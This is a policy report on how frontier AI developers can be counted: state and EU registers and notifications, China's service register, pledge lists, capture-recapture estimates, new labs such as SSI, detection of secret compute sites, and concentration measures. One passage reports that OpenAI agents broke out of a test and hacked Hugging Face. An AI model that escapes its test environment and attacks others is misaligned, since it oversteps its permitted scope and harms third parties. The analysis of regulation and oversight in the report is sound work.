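Only the developer knows for certain how much compute it used and what unreleased models it has. Outsiders have to infer these facts or wait for the company to publish them, but a law can require the company to report them. A list compiled from these reports includes only organisations that meet the law's definition, and the definitions in force differ a good deal.

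### How a register works

A register of AI developers usually works in five steps:

1. A law sets a trigger, such as training a model with more than 10^26 operations.
2. Each developer works out whether it has met the trigger.
3. A developer that has met it notifies the authority and supplies the required details.
4. The authority checks what it receives and looks for developers that should have notified it but didn't.
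5. The authority publishes some of the information and keeps the rest secret.

Most of this reporting depends on developers assessing themselves correctly. They have much better data than outsiders, but they still have to decide what to count. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, for example, training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate text and another 8 × 10^24 to train a model on it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, but a developer that counted only the training run would not report the model.

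Some developers don't comply even when their duties are clear. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, an AI accountability lab in Dublin, counts 39 summaries and 20 other models that, in its assessment, should have had one. If each summary covers one model, about a third were missing. AIAL could notice the missing summaries because the models were public, but a missing notification about a secret model would be far harder to notice.

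The authorities also have few people to do the checking. When the EU gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

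### New York's register

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes closest to an official list of frontier developers. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to register.

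Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration website on 10 November 2026. Companies must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names any covered company.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a company to file every name under which it does business, which would help a researcher follow a lab through name changes like xAI's. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners with at least 50 percent, so an investor with 40 percent, who might effectively control it, wouldn't appear. Companies must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

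The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company on the list considers itself above both thresholds. Public estimates of training compute currently put very few developers above 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic, Google and Meta all register in January, outsiders will learn that each has crossed that line, even if none of them publishes a compute figure. The list would also be a rough check on forecasts of how many models exceed the threshold, although it will name developers rather than models.

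The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company required to register. The stronger incentive is that the law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. Registered companies also share the cost of running the scheme, so each pays less if the state finds a rival that should have registered.

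New York requires all frontier developers, including those too small to register, to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports contain some of the most useful information about developers, but Bot Mutiny notes that they are exempt from the state's public records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share such reports with other states. This would also help regulators compare their lists of developers.

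### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same two tests as the RAISE Act. In March 2026, New York's legislators amended their law, including some of its key definitions, to bring it closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

California has no register of frontier developers. A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework on its own website, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A researcher could make a list by searching for these documents, but would have to know which websites to search. Some companies that don't meet the legal tests may also publish a framework voluntarily.

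SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes. This is sensible, because fixed thresholds go out of date. But the department can't change the definitions itself, so an outdated threshold stays in place until the legislature acts. A change would also mean that counts based on the law were no longer comparable over time. If the state raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, the number of frontier developers could fall immediately, even if no company had changed what it does.

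Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), developing a model explicitly triggers the law, though the main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys one. The law also requires annual third-party audits. An auditor with access to a company's records could check its compute figures, unlike an official who sees only a form. New York may follow. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the RAISE Act that would require audits by state-licensed auditors.

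### The EU's notifications and its list of models

The EU AI Act also has two levels, but both depend on the model rather than on revenue. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk.

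According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company responsible for the model, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the higher category.

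The Commission can also put a model in that category on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, its test results and how many people use it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. These powers make the EU's definition more flexible than New York's. For example, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission could still decide that it poses systemic risk.

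Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no deadline for the first edition. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list, so outsiders cannot use it to count developers.

The Commission must have a working list of its own, however. Providers have had to notify it since August 2025. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it states that most of the relevant providers have signed its code of practice, which it could hardly know without knowing who those providers are.

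When the list appears, it will name models, so a researcher will have to group them by developer. It will also include only models that the Act covers. A Chinese model trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP could be absent because its developer doesn't offer it in Europe.

### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission's AI Office first used its enforcement powers by sending AI companies formal requests for information. It sent them on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one.

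The figure of more than 30 seems to be right, but it counts companies that received questions about copyright, not frontier developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the figure, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received separate questions about safety and security, but didn't say how many. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The number of frontier developers among the recipients is therefore unknown.

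The AI Office's choice of recipients makes the number even less useful as a count. It sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published their training data summary or had not answered informal enquiries. It left some leading developers out of the safety requests because it had already been in close contact with them. A company could therefore be missing because it was small, had complied or was already talking to the AI Office.

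*More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission didn't disclose who received the requests. The Commission confirmed contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, but not that either received a request. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients, alongside more than 30 others, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

### China's register of public services

China has had a public register of generative AI services since 2023, but its purpose is to control what those services say to the public. Companies must register a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it is open to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must pass a security assessment first, so registration works much like a licence. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

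The administration publishes the names of registered services and the companies behind them. By the end of 2024, it had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year, and the total has grown since. Local offices had separately recorded 105 applications that used somebody else's registered model. This separation helps exclude many companies that only build products on other developers' models, but a company that makes modest changes to an open-weight model may still register the result as its own.

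The register has no compute threshold, so most of its entries are far from the frontier. It can still help find Chinese developers that other methods miss, because a Chinese company can't legally launch a public chatbot without going through the process. The first services approved, in August 2023, included those of Baidu, ByteDance and Zhipu. A researcher could start with the registered companies and then check which have large numbers of chips or strong models.

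### The US proposal of 2024

The United States nearly had a national reporting system. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to report every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months.

The proposal also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. This would have included cloud companies that rent chips to developers. The department could have compared the two sets of reports and asked questions if a cluster was busy but no developer had reported a large run.

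The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. That figure is sometimes useful as an official estimate of how small the field was in 2024, but it is a maximum and includes cluster owners as well as developers.

The department never put the rule into force. The rule was based on an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. A register created by legislation is harder to abolish, which matters to anyone who wants to compare counts over several years.

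### Three invented firms

It is easier to see what these definitions include by applying them to particular cases. Suppose that three firms all operate in New York:

- Alder has annual revenue of $5 billion and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. Its largest model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and it sells the model in Europe.
- Birch is a start-up with revenue of $20 million. It spends $600 million a year on AI research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which it also sells in Europe.
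- Cedar has revenue of $2 billion and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. It has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP but uses it only inside the company and never plans to release it.

The last column of the table shows a possible test based on research spending, which no current law uses.

| Firm | New York's register | EU notification | 2024 US proposal | Over $1 billion in AI research spending |
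|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No | Yes | Only if it had a large enough cluster | Yes |
| Birch | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

Alder has no duties under the RAISE Act, regardless of its wealth or how good its model is. The EU would require a notification. But if Alder had trained its model more efficiently and used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would not have had to notify, and the Commission would have had to notice the model and designate it.

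Birch is a frontier developer in New York but not a large one. It has to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, but it won't be on the state's list. Young laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence could be in this position if they train a model above the threshold before they have much revenue. If a company with high revenue bought control of Birch, the combined revenue would probably make it a large frontier developer.

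The revenue test also adds a delay. If Birch's revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer only in 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. By then Birch might have trained another generation of models.

Cedar has to register in New York, because the duty applies to anyone who meets the two tests and develops or operates a frontier model there. In California, it would have to publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It wouldn't have to publish a transparency report, because it never releases the model.

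Cedar's position in the EU is much less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A provider is normally someone who puts a model on the market. Huxiu argues that this leaves a gap, because the duties to test a model and report serious incidents may not apply until it is released.

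The Commission takes a broader view of when the duties begin, saying that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This makes sense for a company that intends to release its model later, but it doesn't settle whether Cedar is a provider. The Act's preamble suggests that internal use can count as putting a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. Cedar might therefore have to notify the Commission if the model helped run a service for its customers, but not if it only helped staff with research.

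In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Narayan notes that most of them were instances of an unreleased research model. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after such incidents, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. If it doesn't, a developer could keep its strongest models off the EU's list by using them only internally.

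### Model triggers and company triggers

The threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is a model-based trigger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for triggers based on the company instead, such as its spending on AI research and development.

The argument for placing legal duties on companies rather than on individual models is partly that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Many of the risks also come from how a company works, including how well it protects its secrets and how it uses models internally. These practices affect all of its models, so it would be odd if the duty to manage them depended on whether one particular model had passed a threshold.

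A spending test is also fairly stable. A company that spent $2 billion on AI research last year will probably spend a similar amount or more this year, whereas its newest model might be above or below a compute threshold. Companies already keep accounts of their research spending, and auditors know how to check them. Small companies and universities can be confident that the law won't apply to them.

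The main argument for model-based triggers is that a model's danger doesn't depend on who owns it. Spending tests would tend to miss efficient developers such as DeepSeek. Birch also falls below the $1 billion threshold, despite having trained one of the largest models in the world. A model-based trigger can also give the authorities notice at a definite point, before training starts.

Research spending is also hard to define. A carmaker may spend billions of dollars on self-driving software without training anything like a frontier model. At a company like Google, an accountant would have to decide how much of the spending on chips, search and advertising counts as AI research. A company with several subsidiaries might divide its spending among them, so the law would have to add up spending across the whole corporate group, as the New York and California tests do for revenue.

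Under the state laws, a large frontier developer has to meet both a compute test and a revenue test. Requiring both makes the list precise but reduces its coverage. Of the three invented firms, only Cedar is on New York's register. A rule that required either 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in AI research spending would include all three. It would also include some carmakers and other companies that don't belong, but it is still the better rule for finding developers. The case for requiring both is stronger when registration brings expensive duties, as it does in New York.

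### Lists of companies that signed a pledge

Official lists of companies that signed voluntary commitments can look like registers, but they include only companies that chose to sign, and usually only those invited to do so.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a surprisingly good list of frontier developers when compared with Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. All six signatories, including Nvidia, are among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. The six missing developers are Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu. Most of them are foreign companies, which had little reason to sign a commitment with the American president.

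Six weeks later, ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a French initiative. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. Google and Meta had both signed the White House Accord. A researcher who used only the Paris list would miss Google for reasons unrelated to the size or quality of its models.

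The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more closely tied to the law, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, as noted in IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025). More than two dozen companies had signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among them, but many of the others were small European firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

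Five of the 12 developers on Epoch's list had signed at least part of the code by then: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They made up about a fifth of the signatories. No Chinese developer had signed. Meta had publicly refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal didn't exempt it from the Act, so it would still belong on a legal register.

Researchers also have to check which code a list of signatories belongs to. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions more than 180 signatories, but they signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, which an organisation can sign without ever having trained a model.

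## Estimating the developers that lists miss

Every method of counting misses some developers, but not always the same ones, so a monitor can get a fuller list by merging the lists from several methods. The monitor can also use the overlap between those lists to estimate roughly how many developers are on none of them.

### Merging lists

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of very large models has 12 developers, and its September 2026 capability data have 13 within 20 points of the leader. Matching by exact name finds only five developers on both lists: Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI. Eight are actually on both, but three appear under different names, because xAI became SpaceXAI, Zhipu became Z.ai, and one list has Google where the other has Google DeepMind. The merged list should have 17 developers, but matching by exact name gives 20.

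The compiler can handle xAI and Zhipu with a table of former names. For Google, the compiler has to decide whether to list subsidiaries separately from their parent companies. The compiler also needs rules for mergers and for companies that lose their whole team, such as Essential AI.

The two Epoch lists are also more than a year apart. Thinking Machines had not released a model of its own in mid-2025, and Inflection was no longer a serious contender by September 2026. The compiler should choose one date and check whether each developer belonged on the list then.

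Each entry should list its sources, their dates and the evidence they give. If a source turns out to be wrong, the compiler can see which entries depend on it. The list also shows when one source takes its data from another. Stanford HAI takes its notable models from Epoch's data, so the two count as one source for a developer that appears in both.

### Capture–recapture

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two lists of developers, with the shared names in place of the marked fish. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives the estimated total, *N*, from the lengths of the lists, *n*1 and *n*2, and the number of names they share, *m*:

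*N* = *n*1 × *n*2 ÷ *m*

In an invented example, lists of 12 and 15 developers share nine names, so together they have 18 distinct names. The first list includes nine of the 15 developers on the second, so it seems to cover 60 percent of all developers. If 12 developers are 60 percent of the total, the total is 20, and two developers are on neither list.

The formula tends to give too high a number when the lists are short, and it fails completely when they share no names. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

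*N* = (*n*1 + 1) × (*n*2 + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

In the example this gives 13 × 16 ÷ 10 − 1 = 19.8, almost the same answer. But an interval method suited to small samples gives a 95 percent range of 18 to 33. The result is also sensitive to matching errors. If one of the nine matches were a mistake, the simple formula would give 22.5 instead of 20.

Epidemiologists use capture–recapture to check how complete disease registers are. Allen and colleagues used it in 2019 to estimate how many people inject drugs in a rural county in Appalachia, a population that nobody can list directly. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for frontier AI developers.

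Multiplying the lengths of the two Epoch lists and dividing by the number of developers on both gives 12 × 13 ÷ 8 = 19.5, or two or three developers beyond the 17 known ones. Meituan, which is on neither list, is plausibly one of them. Exact name matching would not recognise three renamed or differently labelled companies as the same on both lists, which would raise the estimate to 31 and add about a dozen developers that don't exist.

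### Why the estimate can be badly wrong

The formula assumes that every developer is equally likely to appear on a given list, but OpenAI is on nearly every list and an obscure company may be on none.

Suppose there are 35 developers, ten famous and 25 obscure. Two lists each include all ten famous developers and five obscure ones, with one obscure name in common. Each list has 15 names and they share 11, so the formula gives about 20. Estimating the famous and obscure developers separately gives the correct total of 35, but that result depends on a single shared obscure name. If the lists shared two obscure names, the separate estimates would total 22 or 23.

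The lists also have to be independent. Epoch AI compiled both lists in the real example, so a developer that its staff know well is likely to be on both, which again makes the estimate too low. GCRI's two surveys of AGI projects are even less independent, because the researchers began the second with the names from the first.

Other errors make the estimate too high. A compute list favours developers with large budgets, while a performance list also includes efficient ones such as DeepSeek, so the two overlap less than random samples would. Wrong entries also raise the estimate. Removing Aramco and Inflection from the compute list, on the grounds that neither is a leading contender, lowers the result from 19.5 to about 16. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other, but 20 developers are too few for this to work well.

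No adjustment can account for developers that had no chance of being on any list. For example, lists of released models can't be used to estimate how many companies have released nothing. A monitor would do better to publish the 17 names, say that a few more are probably missing, and look directly for the kinds of developer that the lists can't include.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known developer of this kind. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". The company has no revenue, and 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) notes that it published no research in its first two years.

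It has raised about $8 billion, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts about new AI labs. The total consists of $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, though the last figure is unofficial.

NVIDIA (2026) announced only a "substantial investment", and *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* attributes the $5 billion figure to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg. SSI's total funding could also be higher. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites data from the financial research firm PitchBook that put it at $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, which would make it about $12 billion now. Either sum would pay for many training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at roughly $120 million each.

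SSI's computing capacity is harder to judge. Until the Nvidia deal, it relied mainly on Google's TPUs, according to *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* (卜). A dataset of chip owners would therefore have credited those chips to Google. The deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of systems. FutureSearch calls this priority access, though Nvidia's announcement doesn't use that term. SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), but it hasn't published its starting capacity, so outsiders can't convert this into a number of chips. Sutskever's July 2025 message to staff and investors was no more specific: "We have the compute, we have the team" (SSI, 2025).

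Little is publicly known about SSI's staff either. 智东西 found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer. FutureSearch estimates that SSI has around 50 staff, but could verify only two as former senior staff of the three biggest labs.

Rumours of a first model from SSI circulated in August 2026, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one might appear soon. FutureSearch updated its page after another lab's release in mid-October, and still describes SSI as a lab that "ships nothing on purpose". Counting developers by their stated aims is the only method so far that clearly identifies SSI.

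### Forecasts for the new labs

In August 2026, FutureSearch forecast when six new labs with famous founders would have a frontier model. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. SSI's range starts in November 2027, so FutureSearch gives it a one-in-ten chance of having a frontier model by then.

| Lab | Compute, end of 2028 (GW) | First frontier model | Total raised by end of 2028 | Senior staff from the three biggest labs, August 2027 |
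|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.29 (0.06–1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027–July 2039) | $12.5bn ($8bn–$34bn) | 3 (2–7) |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 (0.15–1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028–June 2041) | $8.8bn ($2bn–$25bn) | 6 (3–12) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 (0.01–0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028–never) | $7.6bn ($3bn–$18bn) | 14 (2–31) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 (0.025–0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029–never) | $4.5bn ($1.1bn–$15bn) | 7 (4–14) |
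| Discovery Loop | 0.21 (0.01–1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029–never) | $6.5bn ($0.8bn–$30bn) | 12 (6–26) |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 (0.003–0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030–never) | $2.6bn ($1bn–$9bn) | 2 (0–5) |

FutureSearch started its funding forecasts from the money each lab had already raised. It then lowered many of the estimates because larger companies might buy some labs and investors might provide computing credits instead of cash. It doesn't explain in any detail how it arrived at the probabilities, so outsiders can't check them until the outcomes are known.

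The dates also depend on a demanding definition. A released model counts as "frontier" only if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index, while an unreleased one needs credible reporting and expert assessment. A lab could train a very large model years before any of its models met this standard. Even the low figure for SSI, 0.06 GW, would power about 53,000 H100 equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's chips. That is enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in under two months. The compute column is therefore more useful than the dates to a regulator with a fixed compute threshold.

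AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded, fits the definition poorly. LeCun doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI, and the lab is building a different kind of system that a text-based index can't measure. FutureSearch acknowledges that its forecasts could miss the lab's success.

### The order in which signals appear

One might expect a new lab to become visible in stages: its founders leave their old employer, then it raises money, signs a contract for chips, advertises jobs, publishes papers and releases a model. Three recent entrants partly follow this order.

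| | SSI | Thinking Machines | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2024 | February 2025 | March 2024 |
| First round of $1 billion or more | September 2024 | July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Major chip deal | Nvidia, July 2026 | Nvidia, March 2026 | SpaceX lease, by October 2026 |
| First large model | None confirmed | July 2026 | October 2026 |

Thinking Machines and Reflection each released their first large model 12 months after raising $2 billion. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a regulator who writes to a company when it raises this much money may have about a year before the company releases its first large model. Neither model was near the frontier. Reflection's scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when fifth place required 54.

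The middle stages follow a less consistent order. SSI's website invited applications long before the Nvidia deal, and the company has published no papers. Reflection grew from about 60 people in autumn 2025 to about 230 the following August, so most of its hiring came between its big funding round and its first model. At Discovery Loop, the founders' departure, the first funding and the first year's compute became public at the same time, because Google's parent company invested in the company and supplied its chips.

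A chip contract may also come long after a lab first gets chips. Nvidia agreed to provide Thinking Machines with at least a gigawatt of new systems from early 2027, but the lab had already trained its first model on other Nvidia hardware by then. Rental deals can matter as much as these large contracts. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month, which would rent about 120,000 H100e at $1.70 each per hour. Even at twice that price, Reflection could rent enough compute to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven weeks.

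This order applies only to start-ups. An established company such as Meituan can pay for a large model out of its existing business, so there may be no famous departure or funding round to notice.

### Secret state projects

A government could build a frontier model without raising money from investors, publishing anything or releasing the result. The remaining evidence would be physical, and the amount would depend on the project's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which sites outsiders could detect. The table combines its descriptions of the cooling equipment with the time a site of each size would need for a training run at 40 percent utilisation.

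| Chips (H100e) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | The same on a much larger scale | 3 days | 29 days |

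A site with 10,000 H100e fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of this size or larger if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection quickly gets harder for smaller sites.

This limit comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it is unknown whether the software can find sites of that size. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers.

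Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A site at the top of that range could repeat the largest publicly known training run, Grok 4's, in about five months, but it would have only about 6 percent of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A secret project of this size could exceed every legal threshold in force, though it would probably struggle to keep up with the leading companies.

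Electricity records would help less than the scale of these projects suggests. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand. A state could also avoid the public grid, though the site would still have to get rid of its heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

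The number of researchers might not reveal a project either, since SSI has attracted billions of dollars with about 50 staff. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. If a researcher only stops publishing, that is weak evidence, because many who join private labs also stop. Building and running the data centre takes many more people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) mentions operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, any of whom might reveal an undeclared site in an interview.

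Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency seems to identify suspected secret sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. If AI follows the same pattern, researchers who rely on public data are unlikely to be the first to find a secret project.

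Chip production sets a rough limit on hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten start with the roughly 20.2 million H100e produced so far, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a named company. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for more than 30 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, so the limit rules out very little. The limit also doesn't apply to a government that secretly uses chips in a known company's data centre, where satellites can see the building and the owner is already on every list.

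## Measuring concentration among developers

Even a complete list of developers wouldn't show how evenly they share the field's resources. Suppose two countries each have five developers. In the first, each developer has 20 percent of the country's computing power. In the second, one has 80 percent and the others have 5 percent each. The count is the same for both, although the largest developer in the second country has four times as much computing power as its rivals combined.

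### Ways to summarise shares

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms. The four largest developers have 80 percent in the first country and 95 percent in the second. This ratio needs little data, but it doesn't show how the firms at the top divide their share.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) does. It adds up the squares of all the percentage shares:

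HHI = *s*1² + *s*2² + … + *sn*²

The first country has an HHI of 5 × 20² = 2,000, and the second has 80² + 4 × 5² = 6,500. A monopoly would have 10,000. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the probability that two randomly picked units, such as chips, belong to the same firm.

The effective number of developers is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which gives 5 for the first country and about 1.5 for the second. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits this interpretation of the HHI to a 1969 work by Adelman.

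The HHI squares each developer's percentage share, so small developers barely affect it. A developer with 1 percent of the field adds only one point. Overlooking a few small developers therefore changes the HHI much less than it changes a count.

Some researchers also use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same share) to nearly 1 (one participant has everything). Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the HHI emphasises the leaders, while the Gini coefficient compares all participants. If 95 tiny start-ups join five equal developers, the HHI stays at about 2,000, but the Gini coefficient jumps from 0 to about 0.95. The Gini coefficient is therefore a poor measure for frontier AI, where the number of tiny firms included depends mostly on where a researcher stops counting.

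### Compute at five labs

Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, as first published, give these results if the five labs are treated as the whole field:

| Lab | Thousand H100e | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0% | 101 |
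| Total | 6,127 | 100% | 2,219 |

An HHI of about 2,220 means an effective number of 4.5 developers, so the field is nearly as balanced as it would be with five equal labs. Epoch later raised its estimate for SpaceXAI, which lowers the index by only eight points.

DeepMind's figure is the most uncertain. At the top of its interval, 2.549 million H100e, the HHI rises to about 2,450 and the effective number falls to 4.1. At the bottom, 1.008 million, the HHI is again about 2,220, because OpenAI's larger share offsets DeepMind's smaller one. Errors in the estimates affect these measures less than the choice of which developers to count.

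### Changing the denominator

The calculation assumes that no other developers exist. If the missing ones have a fraction *r* of the field's compute, the correct figure is:

HHI = 2,219 × (1 − *r*)² + the squared shares of the missing developers

Chinese organisations, for example, had about 1.66 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips. Adding all of it to the field makes *r* 21 percent. The HHI would be about 1,370 if many small developers shared this compute and about 1,830 if one developer had it all. Either way, leaving China out makes the field look more concentrated than it is. The labs inside Microsoft and Amazon are missing too.

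Developers' shares can also be measured against all the AI compute in the world, a much larger denominator. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025 and that the five labs together probably used less than half. If 16 million H100e were operating, the five labs had 38 percent and contributed only 325 points to the HHI. Even if users as large as OpenAI had all the rest, the HHI would be just under 1,000.

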